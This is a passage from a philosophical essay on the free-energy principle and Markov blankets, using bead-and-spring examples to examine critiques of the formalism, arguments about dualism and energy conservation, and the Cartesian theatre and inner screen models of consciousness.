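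Even where the requirements hold, the gradients may describe little of what a system does. The derivation uses the average flow, meaning the average rate of change of a state for a fixed blanket. This differs from the rate at which the average itself changes. In the three-bead example, wherever the middle bead is held, the right-hand bead's average is the point where the pulls of its springs cancel, so the average flow is always zero. But when the middle bead drifts from 2 to 1, the right-hand bead's average falls from 1 to 0.5, so the belief changes even though the average flow remains zero. The equation of motion for an individual bead is still correct, but it doesn't describe how the average, which now encodes the belief, changes over time.

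Aguilera and colleagues also considered the defence that inference holds only on average. They gave the example of a two-variable system that spirals in towards its resting point even though its average flow points away from that point. They compared the defence to the statement that organisms, on average, maximise the number of genes they pass on, which is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next.

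Heins and Da Costa (2022) defended the principle in reply, in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They accepted that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket and derived the exact condition under which it produces one. They argued that whether such systems are rare depends on which systems one expects to find in nature. If each part interacts only with its neighbours, most of the terms that could prevent a blanket are zero, and in large systems the rest are likely to cancel or vanish. They left open whether realistic models behave this way. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledged an ambiguity in earlier papers about the flow of a system's most likely state, but argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted the gradients and minima of free energy.

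Results for nonlinear systems are mixed. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021) identifies a blanket in an approximation to two coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in a pair of coupled Lorenz systems or in an Ising model, a network of interacting two-state units. In the Ising model, systems further from equilibrium also tended to be further from having a blanket. Conor Heins co-wrote both this paper and the reply, so the two sides seem to agree on the mathematics. Their remaining disagreement is about which systems resemble living things, and only measurements or realistic models can settle it.

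### From states to paths

Friston's group now assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of momentary states, and no longer assumes a steady state (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*). A blanket now means that the path of the inside is independent of the path of the outside, given the entire path of the boundary.

Knowing the boundary's whole history removes much of the earlier difficulty. The unwanted correlations arose because the boundary's past states had affected both the inside and the outside, and the full history accounts for those effects. If the random fluctuations are independent and so are the starting states, the pattern of influences is enough to guarantee the blanket.

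However, the new definition of a blanket differs from the old one, and some systems satisfy only one of them. The three beads have a blanket in the old sense but not in the new one. Both end beads push the middle one, so an observer can infer the sum of their positions from its movements. If the observer then learns that the right-hand bead was far to the right, they will conclude that the left-hand bead was probably further left than they had thought. The row of four beads has a blanket in both senses. If a blanket is part of what grounds a mind, defenders of that view need a better reason to prefer one definition than that it makes a proof easier.

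The inferential reading also becomes more selective, as Friston and colleagues offer it for "certain kinds of particles". The most likely internal path encodes the belief, and internal states always follow that path only in particles large enough for random fluctuations to be negligible. Among these they single out "strange" particles, whose active states affect internal states only through sensory states. One can describe a strange particle as inferring its own actions, and they suggest that such particles may be the right way to describe sentient behaviour. A strange particle is a more plausible candidate for a mind than a thermometer, but many things with blankets lack the additional structure that distinguishes it.

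*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) is about how to detect blankets, so it also treats their existence as something to establish case by case.

### Which side has the beliefs?

Suppose a system meets every condition. Its blanket is defined the same way from both sides, because if the inside is independent of the outside given the boundary, the outside is also independent of the inside. In the row of three beads, a left-hand bead at 1 encodes the belief that the right-hand bead is at about 1, give or take 0.7. The left-hand bead's free energy has the same formula as the right-hand bead's, and its movements reduce that free energy in the same way.

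The point doesn't depend on the symmetry of the beads. Aguilera and colleagues derived a map from internal to external averages for linear systems, then inverted it to get one in the other direction. The first map requires at least as many internal states as blanket states, and the second requires at least as many external states as blanket states. The world outside an organism usually has far more states than the organism does, so the second requirement is easier to meet, and by this standard the pond has beliefs about the bacterium.

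Dividing the boundary into sensory and active states doesn't help distinguish the bacterium from the pond, because the labels swap when the pond is treated as the system. A state through which the pond affects the bacterium is sensory for the bacterium and active for the pond. The strange particles might differ from their surroundings in a way that doesn't depend on this choice, but only where the surroundings don't meet the mirror-image condition.

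Aguilera and colleagues also showed that the map does not require a blanket. The heights of three sisters are correlated through their parents, and two of the heights remain correlated even given the third, so the third is not a blanket between them. Yet for each height of the third sister, there is an expected height for each of the other two, and one expectation can be mapped to the other. The existence of the map is therefore no evidence that a boundary plays any special role.

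The symmetry does not refute Markovian monism, which says only that a blanket is part of what gives a system any mental properties it has. But Markovian monism associates the extrinsic geometry with mind, and that geometry is present on both sides of every suitable boundary. Something else has to explain why the bacterium, and not the pond, is the candidate for having a mind.

### One system, many beliefs

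Even for a system on the right side of the boundary, there may be more than one set of beliefs to ascribe. Someone who explains a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it is taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance". McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) expressed a version of this idea mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*.

They imagine a theorist who knows how a robot would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for an imaginary environment and a goal for which that behaviour would give the best possible chance of success. If such a pair exists, the theorist may treat the robot as pursuing that goal and believing that it is in that environment. The environment need not resemble the real one.

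Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, we can always say that the robot believes it will succeed whatever it does, which makes any behaviour optimal. There are generally many interpretations, and they can differ even in how the robot updates its beliefs. It may use only the ordinary Bayesian rule, or it may also update as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded, even though it receives no such signal. McGregor and colleagues show that for any interpretation of the second sort, there is one of the first sort that gives each possible behaviour the same chance of success as the original does. They cite similar results for interpretations of a system's internal states, so the problem extends beyond outward behaviour.

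A defender of the free-energy principle can reply that it leaves less freedom. Once someone has divided a system into inside, boundary and outside, the system's real statistics fix the generative model, and the posterior given the blanket is unique. This singles out one belief, the one an ideal statistician would hold. But what a system believes is normally a separate question from what it ought to believe, and defining the belief as the posterior merges the two. If one drops that definition so that the system can be wrong, several beliefs may fit the same motion, as in the row of four beads.

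McGregor and colleagues regard the many interpretations as a strength because they treat the intentional stance as one an observer may choose to take. The interpretations are harder to reconcile with Markovian monism, whose second aspect is a geometry of distances between beliefs. Those distances change with the beliefs one ascribes to the system, even when its motion stays the same.

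## Does the principle rule out dualism?

Even if a system has an exact Markov blanket and everyone agrees on which beliefs its internal states encode, its experiences could still be something over and above its physical states. Friston and colleagues reject this possibility in their 2020 paper, subtitled "From Cartesian Duality to Markovian Monism". Their short argument relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the mathematics.

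### The argument against dualism

The argument runs as follows:

1. If one can describe a system's movements as the updating of beliefs, one can describe the same movements equally well without mentioning beliefs.
2. The belief description therefore adds no irreducible property to the physical one.
3. Anyone who thinks there are irreducible mental properties must posit them in addition to the properties a system gets from its blanket, and largely independently of them.
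4. In that case, a system would not have its mental properties even partly by virtue of having a blanket.
5. But any system with mental properties does have them partly by virtue of having a blanket.
6. So there are no irreducible mental properties, and dualism is false.

The row of beads illustrates the first step, since the pull of the springs and the slope of free energy predict the same movement. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston uses "as if" for this kind of mathematical equivalence, which is open to several interpretations. He compares it to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. This describes the moon's path exactly, but landing there requires a finer description.

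The first two steps undermine one argument for property dualism, that two geometries must belong to two kinds of property, but they don't count against property dualism itself. People who think pain is irreducible generally think so because of what pain is like, not because of an equation about beliefs.

The conclusion therefore depends on the fifth step, which is one half of Markovian monism. The argument uses this step to establish the other half, the claim that there is only one kind of irreducible property. Friston and colleagues say that they have to reject dualism if they assume that the blanket is relevant to the mind. Without that assumption, they accept that dualism is consistent with the extrinsic geometry and call it "more or less orthogonal" to the formal treatment.

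They offer little support for the assumption beyond saying that they believe it. In this framework everything that lasts as a distinct thing has a boundary, including lecterns and thermometers, so a dualist would also expect every creature with a mind to have one. They are more specific about sleep, which for simplicity they treat as a temporary separation of the internal states from the blanket. Free energy then loses its inaccuracy term and only complexity remains, so the sleeping brain appears to be simplifying its model of the world, which they connect with dreaming. If this is right, dreams depend on what the brain is doing, which most dualists already accept.

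### Experience tied to the blanket by law

A dualist could grant the assumption and still resist the conclusion. According to the third step, irreducible mental properties would be both additional to the properties that come with a blanket and largely independent of them. But additional properties need not be independent, because a law of nature can make one property depend on another without making them the same.

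Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, defends a dualism of this kind, which he calls "naturalistic dualism". He proposes that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, like mass, charge and space-time. He compares this proposal to nineteenth-century physics, when James Clerk Maxwell and others could not explain electromagnetism mechanically and so added charge and electromagnetic forces to the basic features of the world. Basic psychophysical laws would specify which experiences accompany which physical processes, supplementing the laws of physics without interfering with them.

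Chalmers suggests, as a candidate for the basic law, that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical aspect and a phenomenal, or experienced, aspect. He defines information as a set of distinct physical states whose differences have effects further along some causal pathway. His main evidence is that experience and processing have matching structures. Colour experiences vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. Someone who knew only about the processing could work out how colour experiences resemble and differ from each other, but not what it is like to see red.

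The same idea could apply to the extrinsic geometry. The law might be that whenever internal states encode beliefs about the outside, there are experiences whose similarities match the distances between those beliefs. A system with no blanket would encode no such beliefs and so would have no experiences. Experience would then depend on the blanket, as the 2020 argument assumes, but it would still be irreducible because the law would not follow from physics. Friston and colleagues come close to this view when they write that felt qualities, if there are any, are more likely to belong to belief updating than to the physical description.

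Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "by virtue of" means. A wire has a magnetic field around it by virtue of carrying a current, even though the field is distinct from the current and a law connects the two. If a system has experiences by virtue of its blanket in this sense, the dualist can accept the fifth step and reject the fourth. In a stronger sense, water is liquid by virtue of how its molecules move past one another, and no extra law is needed to connect the movement with the liquidity. If mental properties depend on the blanket in this stronger sense, the argument is valid, but it assumes that mental properties consist partly in having a blanket, which no property dualist would grant.

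The law has its own problems. Chalmers expects basic laws to be simple and thinks notions such as "awareness" and "organization" are too high-level to appear in them. An approximate blanket seems no better suited, because it would be strange for a basic law to take effect only when the remaining correlation between inside and outside fell below some threshold. The law would also need a definite set of beliefs for each system and would have to explain why the pond does not have experiences of the bacterium.

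Chalmers calls his double-aspect principle "extremely speculative". He leaves open whether all information has a phenomenal aspect, in which case a thermostat might have a very simple experience, or whether some further condition restricts it. Having a Markov blanket could be that condition, but it would exclude little. Closer to Truth's *Chalmers Double Aspect Theory of Information* points out that naturalistic dualism could be true even if the double-aspect theory were false and some unknown principle connected matter with experience.

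If this kind of dualism is true, the beads or neurons would behave the same way with or without the psychophysical law, so no measurement of their behaviour could count against it. Experience also seems to cause nothing. Chalmers suggests that experience might be the intrinsic nature of the things physics describes, which would give it a subtle causal role, but he adds that a scientific theory can probably ignore this speculation.

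### Where could a separate mind act?

In Descartes's dualism, the mind affects how things move. If a separate mind raises someone's arm, its effect must appear in the Langevin equation's list of states, its flow or its random fluctuations.

The modeller chooses which states to include, and the mathematics does not require them all to be physical. A mind could therefore have its own states, with the brain as its boundary, though this invites the charge of an inner theatre. Kiefer (2020), in *Psychophysical identity and free energy*, argues that the mathematics of inference describes the same relations whether a system is regarded as a mind or a brain. But he acknowledges that treating mental states as internal states begs the question against a radical dualist, who denies that mental states are anywhere inside the body.

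The bead example shows how additional states would affect the statistics. Imagine an invisible fourth bead between the right-hand bead and the wall, joined to each by a spring identical to the others, while someone holds the middle bead still. The variance of the right-hand bead rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An observer could attribute the increase to a weaker spring, but the bead's later positions would also depend on its earlier ones in an unexpected way. The correlation between its displacements one unit of time apart is about 0.14 in the ordinary row and about 0.29 with the invisible bead. Even someone who knows the right-hand bead's present position could better predict its next movement by also using its past positions, because they give information about where the invisible bead is.

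A neuroscientist who found this kind of memory in brain tissue would first look for neurons the electrodes had missed. It is also unclear whether a mind that obeyed such equations would still be immaterial. *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (Cucu and Pitts, 2019) discusses a model by the philosopher Robin Collins in which the soul has mathematically describable properties as well as subjective ones. By Collins's own definition, this makes the soul a physical entity with subjective properties added.

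**An extra force.** The mind could instead push on the internal states. The right-hand bead's equation would become

dμ/dτ = b − 2μ + u + ω

where u is the mind's contribution. Suppose u is always 1 and the middle bead is at 2. The right-hand bead's average displacement then moves from 1 to 1.5, and its variance stays the same.

One can adjust the belief description to fit this. The left-hand bead still averages 1 when the middle bead is at 2, so a right-hand bead at 1.5 now encodes the belief that the left-hand bead is at about 1. The system still has a blanket, and one can still describe it as minimising free energy. Only someone who had measured the springs separately would notice that they don't account for the right-hand bead's position.

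A force that came and went with a person's decisions would be easier to detect, because the right-hand bead would drift at different average rates on different occasions, even with both beads in the same positions. If the mind responded to outside events that had not affected the senses, the two end beads would be correlated even given the middle one, so there would be no blanket.

The mind might act by biasing the random fluctuations, or kicks, which the equation treats as averaging zero. If it gave them an average of 1 to the right, this would have the same effect as an extra force of 1. A less obvious influence would leave the long-run average alone and change only when the kicks to each side occur. Suppose each kick moves a bead one step left or right with equal probability, and a decision raises the chance of the desired direction to 60 per cent for ten kicks. The bead would end up an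 average of two steps further in that direction, but the random spread is about three steps, so nobody could detect the effect of a single decision. Over a thousand decisions, the average shift would be 2 steps, give or take 0.1, so the effect would be clear. If the mind wanted left as often as right, the kicks would still balance overall, and the effect would appear only when someone sorted them by what the person had intended.

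The physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles made a proposal of this kind in 1992. According to *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, they suggested that an external "conscious self" might influence apparently random quantum effects on the release of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals between neurons. If so, the frequency of release during a voluntary act would differ from the frequency that quantum theory predicts for the same physical conditions. Although Bishop and Nasuto (2026) are physicalists, their *From Maps to Metabolism* cites an earlier version by Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper among proposals that would allow consciousness to have causal power.

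In standard quantum theory, observing a system cannot bias the probabilities of the outcomes. *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness* (2018) reports statistical evidence against micro-psychokinesis, the supposed ability of minds to influence such outcomes. This is only indirect evidence against Beck and Eccles, since a dualist can say that each mind acts only on its own brain.

The physicist Henry Stapp proposes that the mind affects the brain without biasing quantum outcomes. In quantum mechanics as John von Neumann formulated it, someone first chooses which question to ask about a system, and chance then determines the answer. Stapp (2008), in *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will*, points out that no known law, not even a statistical one, governs the choice of question, and he suggests that conscious intentions do. They would affect the brain through the quantum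 Zeno effect, in which repeated observation of a system slows its change. The answers to each question would keep their normal probabilities, but a pattern of brain activity would last longer when someone attended to it. The Langevin equation does not include a choice of question, so the free-energy mathematics does not cover this proposal. The proposal also depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics, since many physicists give the mind no special role in measurement.

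### Causal closure

None of these influences would by itself violate the free-energy principle, as long as the system still had a blanket and settled into stable probabilities. But they would violate the causal closure of the physical, which is the starting point of the modern interaction problem. Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause or, where chance is involved, a probability fixed by physical conditions.

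A modeller who lists only physical states and treats everything else as independent noise has assumed causal closure before introducing free energy. Friston likewise starts with an assumption about causation. In his interview with Sobrado, he says that the only real causation is the lawful way in which the present state of the universe determines its future, and he gives the Langevin equation as an example (Friston and Sobrado). He concludes that belief updating and experience don't cause each other, because they are descriptions of the same process. This rules out a mind that interacts with the physical world, but the argument doesn't depend on free energy.

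Dualists who believe in interaction therefore have to deny closure. Stapp does so explicitly. Cucu and Pitts also cite the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argues that belief in closure is self-defeating.

### The conservation of energy

A popular argument for closure is that a mind acting on a brain would create or destroy energy, which physics forbids. Cucu and Pitts think this argument misunderstands the physics. They start from Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which connects conservation laws with symmetries. If the laws governing a system are the same at all times, its energy is conserved, and if they are the same at all places, its momentum is conserved. The converse also holds, so if a symmetry fails, the corresponding conservation law fails too.

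A mind that acts on one brain during one lifetime acts only at certain times and places. Noether's theorem and its converse then imply that energy and momentum are not conserved in that brain while the mind is acting on it, though they are still conserved everywhere else. Anyone who insists that energy must be conserved in brains is assuming that no mind acts on them, which is the point in dispute.

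Many dualists have instead tried to keep the conservation law, and Cucu and Pitts argue that they fail. One suggestion is that the mind only moves energy around, taking as much from one place as it adds in another. But in modern physics, energy is conserved in each region, so the amount in a region changes only when energy crosses its boundary, just as the number of people in a room changes only when someone walks through a door. Energy that vanished in one place and appeared in another would break the law in both. Another suggestion is that the mind has its own energy to exchange with the brain. Nobody has explained what change in a belief would balance the energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second.

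The philosopher E. J. Lowe suggested that the mind might slightly alter the constants of nature inside the brain, such as the charge on the electron, without creating any energy. Cucu and Pitts test this on a simple field, φ (phi), which has one value at each point along a line. A quantity k stands for the constants that the mind could alter. If k changes with time, energy appears at each point at the rate

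½ φ² × ∂k/∂t

where ∂k/∂t is the rate at which k changes there. This is zero only if k is constant or the field is zero. A stretched spring works in a similar way. Its energy is half its stiffness times the square of its extension, so a spring with a stiffness of 1 and an extension of 2 stores 2 units of energy. If a mind raised the stiffness to 1.1 without moving the ends, the spring would store 2.2 units, and the extra 0.2 would have come from nowhere.

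Cucu and Pitts therefore advise dualists to accept that energy is not conserved when minds act. They note that this might have been the usual view in the eighteenth century. Leonhard Euler first formulated local conservation laws, so he can hardly have misunderstood the objection, yet he firmly believed that mind and body interact.

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield has pointed out that the energy involved could also be too small to measure. In the bead example, a constant push of 1 does about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work as it moves the bead's average position from 1 to 1.5, while a human brain uses about 20 joules every second. The change in the bead's position would be much easier to detect than the missing energy.

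Physicalists can still argue by induction that brains conserve energy, since energy is conserved wherever physicists have checked carefully and brains are made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else. Cucu and Pitts reply that this would be decisive against someone who claimed an exception for Venus without giving a reason, but dualists do have arguments for expecting an exception in brains. The strength of the conservation objection then depends on how good those arguments are, so the objection cannot settle the matter on its own.

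They think a good objection to interaction has to come from studying the brain. They doubt that measuring energy is the best way to do this, because physicists can establish conservation only indirectly, by calculating it from other quantities. It would be simpler to show that neuroscience leaves no suitable place for a soul to act. Cucu himself thinks the neuroscience of voluntary action probably contains a gap in the chain of physical causes, which an immaterial mind might fill.

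## Does it bring back a Cartesian inner observer?

Some critics think the free-energy principle brings back Descartes's picture of the mind as an observer shut in behind the senses, who has to work out what lies beyond them. A person can accept this picture without believing in his immaterial soul. The critics object that the principle places a system's beliefs inside a boundary and the things they are about outside it. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*, even write that internal states "see" external ones only through the "veil" of the Markov blanket.

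### The Cartesian theatre

The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the suspect idea the "Cartesian theatre". *Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) describes it as a place in the brain where "it all comes together" for an inner judge. Dennett (1993) uses "Cartesian materialism" for the view that rejects the soul but still holds that people become conscious of a stimulus exactly when its neural effects reach this central place.

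An inner observer would have no obvious role. *The Lure of the Cartesian Sideshow*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that the sense organs have already turned stimuli into patterns of neuron firing, so the brain has no need to turn those patterns back into pictures. If it did, whatever looked at the pictures would need something like eyes, a visual system and an observer of its own, and so on without end.

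The theatre also gives a doubtful account of timing. If someone taps a person's toe and nose at the same moment, the signal from the nose reaches the brain first. In a brain with a theatre, the person would feel the taps in the order their signals reached the stage. Dennett and Kinsbourne's alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, has no stage. Different parts of the brain register the taps at different times, and the person need not feel them in that order. They accept that every conscious mind has a point of view, since a person is in one place and learns of things at certain times, but they object to looking for a smaller observer inside the head.

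### A theatre for dreams

In 2014 Allan Hobson and Friston took up the Cartesian theatre, a metaphor Dennett had meant as a criticism. In their paper *Consciousness, Dreams, and Inference*, the theatre stands for the virtual-reality models with which the brain explains its sensations. They say in the abstract on PhilArchive that this theatre has no internal audience and is a place to rehearse stories and test them against the senses.

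Hobson, Hong and Friston (2014), in *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, propose that the brain is born with a generator of virtual realities, which experience then shapes into a model of the world. During waking, sensory errors keep correcting the model. In rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the brain blocks most sensation and movement, so the model runs freely. They cite an estimate that the share of REM is 100 per cent at 30 weeks of gestation, which would mean that the generator is working before the fetus has anything to see.

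Something like an audience does appear in lucid dreams, in which people know they are dreaming and seem to watch themselves. Hobson and colleagues explain this split between "watcher" and "watched" by the layers of the brain's model. In ordinary REM sleep, chemical signals favour the middle layers over the sensory ones. In lucid dreaming, the prefrontal layers also become active and give the dream a context. They cite an experiment in which a weak alternating current applied to the scalp made dreamers more self-aware. This is evidence that self-awareness depends on particular brain activity, but not that one layer watches another. In their account, every layer makes inferences about other layers, so if inference counted as watching, there would be watchers throughout the brain and no single audience.

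Dolega and Dewhurst objected in 2015 that the theatre metaphor was neither necessary nor desirable. They were sympathetic to the claims about what dreaming is for, but argued that these claims would fail if they depended on a theatre. They restated the position in terms of forward models, which predict the sensory results of an action. Hobson and Friston (2016), in *A Response to Our Theatre Critics*, replied that they "fully concur with the theatre-free formulation" and explained why they had used the metaphor. This was a small concession, since their account keeps its layers, predictions and errors without the theatre.

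### The inner screen

Seven years later, *The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023), which Friston co-wrote, brought back the Cartesian theatre. It uses a version of the free-energy principle based on quantum information theory. It also borrows the holographic principle from physics, according to which an outside observer can learn no more about a region than its boundary can encode. On this view, a Markov blanket works like a screen between two systems. One system writes a string of ones and zeros on it. The other reads the string and writes another of the same length, which the first then reads.

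A system writes one string as its prediction, then reads another as its observation. Variational free energy is the difference between them. If the system writes 10110010 and then reads 10010011, it got two of the eight digits wrong. If the strings always matched, the system and what it observes would be entangled, which in quantum physics means that neither has a state of its own, and there would be no boundary between them. On this account, a system that is separate from what it observes cannot predict it perfectly.

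Ramstead and colleagues add a hypothesis from earlier work by the physicist Chris Fields and others. Any system whose consciousness involves even short-term memory must have an internal screen that divides it into at least two parts. One part can write on the screen and later read what it wrote, which gives the system a memory. This requirement rules out very little, because even single-celled organisms have internal compartments.

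The brain contains nested screens, because single neurons, small circuits, brain regions and whole networks can each have a blanket. Each level of the hierarchy sends predictions to the level below and receives errors back, and the higher levels summarise what happens over longer periods. Most of this information never becomes conscious, so the model needs a way to identify which screens matter for consciousness.

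Ramstead and colleagues pick them out by attention. In predictive models of the brain, attention is the control of precision, which is the weight given to a prediction error. Someone who listens for a faint noise gives more weight to errors from the ears. Ramstead and colleagues call this a covert action because it changes other parts of the brain without changing the outside world. They argue that people can experience only what they can attend to. For example, people feel their breathing but usually not their heartbeat, and according to Ramstead and colleagues the only difference is that people can attend to the effects of breathing. But breathing also moves the chest far more than a resting heart does, and people who have just run upstairs feel their hearts pounding without trying to. So the example doesn't show that attention makes the difference.

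The innermost screen is a blanket with no further blankets inside it. Its active states might be the brainstem cells that regulate arousal by releasing chemicals such as noradrenaline across the brain. Its internal states would be a densely connected group of neurons that send signals to those cells.

### Who watches the screen?

Ramstead and colleagues write that there is "a real sense" in which this model posits a homunculus, a little person in the head who witnesses what is on the screen, and they call their position a "qualified Cartesianism". But there is no blanket inside the innermost part, so this observer has no screen of its own on which to display anything to a further observer, and the regress of observers stops there.

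*Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023) still counts the deepest blanket as a homunculus problem. One reason to agree is that Ramstead and colleagues require the observer to be complex enough to direct attention and action for the whole organism. If it must also understand what is on the screen, the model explains a person's understanding by assuming the same understanding in a smaller part of that person.

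They themselves raise another difficulty, which is that if a blanket marks off each system from its surroundings, the innermost part may be conscious while the person around it is not. They reply that the innermost blanket is part of what consciousness is, whereas the surrounding layers only make such a blanket possible. This comes close to conceding the point, because a beating heart also makes consciousness possible, yet few people would include it in the conscious subject.

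Six of the same seven researchers returned to the problem in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (Fields, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025). They call a model circular if its inner observer has to duplicate the whole person's concepts. In their new design, the person has one set of concepts, such as the ability to recognise a particular laptop, and applies it to an inner screen. Gates connect this screen to the outer boundary. When the gates are open, signals from the world reach the screen and the person perceives; when they are closed, the person's own output returns to the screen and the person imagines. With some gates open and others closed, someone can drive a car while talking silently to themselves. An executive part controls the gates, but the person does not experience what is on that part's own boundary.

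This removes the duplicate, because the whole agent now interprets the screen, but it does not remove every inner subject. Fields and colleagues equate a system's experience with what its boundary encodes, and parts of the system have boundaries too. On this assumption, an *E. coli* cell experiences the nutrients around it, while the pathways that regulate its genes experience the large molecules inside the cell. So instead of a single spectator, there may be many subjects, each experiencing a different environment.

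### Is the mind shut in?

Even without an inner screen, the outer boundary might confine the mind. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, argued in 2016 that a brain which minimises prediction error is "self-evidencing": it gathers evidence for its own model. This requires a boundary between the evidence and the hidden causes that the brain infers from it. Hohwy concludes that the mind is secluded from the world, and more confined to the skull than many philosophers now think. He accepts that this invites scepticism about the outside world. In the row of beads, the right-hand bead would be no different if a concealed machine moved the middle bead exactly as the left-hand bead does.

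Andy Clark, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, accepts that brains predict but rejects the idea that the mind is secluded from the world. He emphasises that perception guides action, and that action changes what the senses receive next. For example, a fielder can solve the problem of catching a high ball partly by running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady speed, without first working out where it will land.

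The beads show that Hohwy and Clark can both be right about the mathematics. If someone holds the right-hand bead at 2 and leaves the others free, the average displacement of the left-hand bead moves from 0 to about 0.67. The inside therefore affects the outside, as Clark stresses, but only through the middle bead, which is Hohwy's point. The equations don't determine whether the fielder's running is part of the fielder's mind or something the mind brings about.

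Enactivists disagree more deeply. They hold that a mind is a living body's activity of making sense of its surroundings. They draw on autopoiesis, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea that a living thing is a network of chemical processes that keeps producing itself and marking itself off from its surroundings. Several writers have treated Markov blankets as a mathematical version of this idea. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that this is a misreading. A cell makes its own membrane, but a Markov blanket is a set of variables that stand in a certain statistical relation, so the middle bead is a blanket even though nothing in the row produced it.

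Di Paolo and colleagues also argue that a steady state excludes historical change. As an animal develops, the variables that describe it can change, and so can the laws that relate them. For example, the variables that describe a tadpole do not include the positions of a frog's legs. Di Paolo and colleagues add that the world helps to make up the activity of sense-making, so it is more than a hidden cause for the animal to infer. Removing words such as "model" and "inference" from the principle would therefore not make it enactive.

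Di Paolo and colleagues direct these objections at the principle as it stood in 2022, and they do not claim to prove that the two approaches cannot be reconciled. The later path-based version no longer needs a steady state, which addresses part of the complaint about history. Ramstead and colleagues also allow a blanket's location to change as material enters and leaves a system. But the path-based version still starts with a fixed list of states and fixed equations of motion, and neither change explains how a cell produces its own boundary.

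### Does an inner boundary imply dualism?

An inner boundary does not divide a person into two substances. Ramstead and colleagues use "dualism" to mean a relation between the inside and outside of a blanket, and this relation depends on which blanket one chooses. A neuron inside the blanket of its brain region is also outside the blanket of the neuron next to it. If being inside made something a mental substance, this neuron would be both mental and not mental. Descartes also held that the mind could exist without the body, whereas the innermost part of the brain depends on the surrounding layers for everything it senses and does.

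Ramstead and colleagues find a sense in which Descartes was right to call the mind unextended. They compare the observer behind the innermost screen to the inside of a black hole, which has no spatial structure that anyone outside can observe. But they also say a mind is a region of the physical world. The neurons in that region take up space and touch other neurons, so Elisabeth's question of how an unextended soul could push a body does not arise.

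In Hobson and colleagues' theory, brain states play certain roles in inference. They acknowledge that this is compatible with physicalism, and also with property dualism if the roles and the states that play them count as distinct properties.

The blanket does separate a knower from what it knows, since a system can access external states only through it. Hohwy keeps this part of Descartes's picture. The separation doesn't make the knower a special kind of thing, because a thermometer is separate from the air in the same way. Nor does it make thoughts private in a way that conflicts with physicalism. Ramstead and colleagues consider the objection that people can see their own internal states in a brain scan. They reply that if this were observation rather than inference, it would temporarily change the blanket. On that view, internal states are unobservable only as long as the blanket stays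 the same.

The free-energy principle does not imply that consciousness has a particular location in the brain, since blankets occur at many scales and the mathematics does not identify any of them as the seat of experience. The inner screen model adds the claim that consciousness has such a location, and Ramstead and colleagues present a site for "a kind of 'Cartesian theatre'" as one of the model's novel predictions. Dennett's objections therefore apply much more directly to the inner screen model than to the principle.

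The site is uncertain. Ramstead and colleagues consider the hippocampus, often placed at the top of the cortical hierarchy, but suggest that structures in the brainstem and hypothalamus may be better candidates for control. Fields and colleagues note that people see and hear a snap of their fingers in the same place, which suggests that the relevant screen lies beyond the point where the brain combines sight and sound. To confirm the model, neuroscientists would have to find a network that has a blanket around it and none within it. Dense internal connections could explain why it has no blankets within it, but strong connections to the rest of the brain would make an exact blanket around it less likely.

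## Why do its authors favour a physicalist reading?

Having rejected dualism, Friston and colleagues call reductive materialism the most coherent of the remaining monist positions, without excluding the others. They object that the others would make a description in terms of beliefs literally true of everything with a Markov blanket, and that some would imply that even a single-celled organism has a mind. A physicalist can instead treat the description as literally true of people but only as a manner of speaking about lecterns.

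### From "as if" to explanation

The argument starts from the continuity between simple and complex systems. A thermometer, a bacterium and a person can all be described as having beliefs. In the simplest cases, this means only that the system behaves "as if" it had beliefs. In the row of beads, for example, the description adds nothing to what we can already predict from the springs.

In a brain, the belief description is more useful because it leaves out detail. Neuroscientists typically assume that a belief corresponds to the average activity of a population of neurons. Suppose that the average firing rate of four neurons encodes how bright a light is. The average is 25 times a second whether they fire 10, 20, 30 and 40 times a second or all fire 25 times a second. The two cases differ physically but encode the same belief, and someone explaining why a person squinted can ignore the difference.

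Friston and colleagues connect this with the idea that causes, including mental ones, are large-scale states. They cite the philosophers James Woodward and David Papineau. Papineau's 2013 essay is titled "Causation is Macroscopic but Not Irreducible". One defence of the idea is that a cause is whatever would have to change for the effect to change. In the row of beads, the middle bead at 0 moves to the right at a rate of 2 whether its neighbours are at 1 and 1 or at 0 and 2, because only the sum of their positions affects it. The sum is therefore a better answer to what moved the middle bead than a full list of positions. Likewise, the belief that the light is bright may be a better answer to why the person squinted than a list of firing rates.

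The large-scale states introduce no new irreducible property. For example, if such a state is the average of four neurons' firing rates, those rates determine the average, and the workings of the neurons explain its effects. Friston and colleagues conclude that conscious systems have more, and more complex, computational properties than non-conscious ones, but none of a fundamentally different kind.

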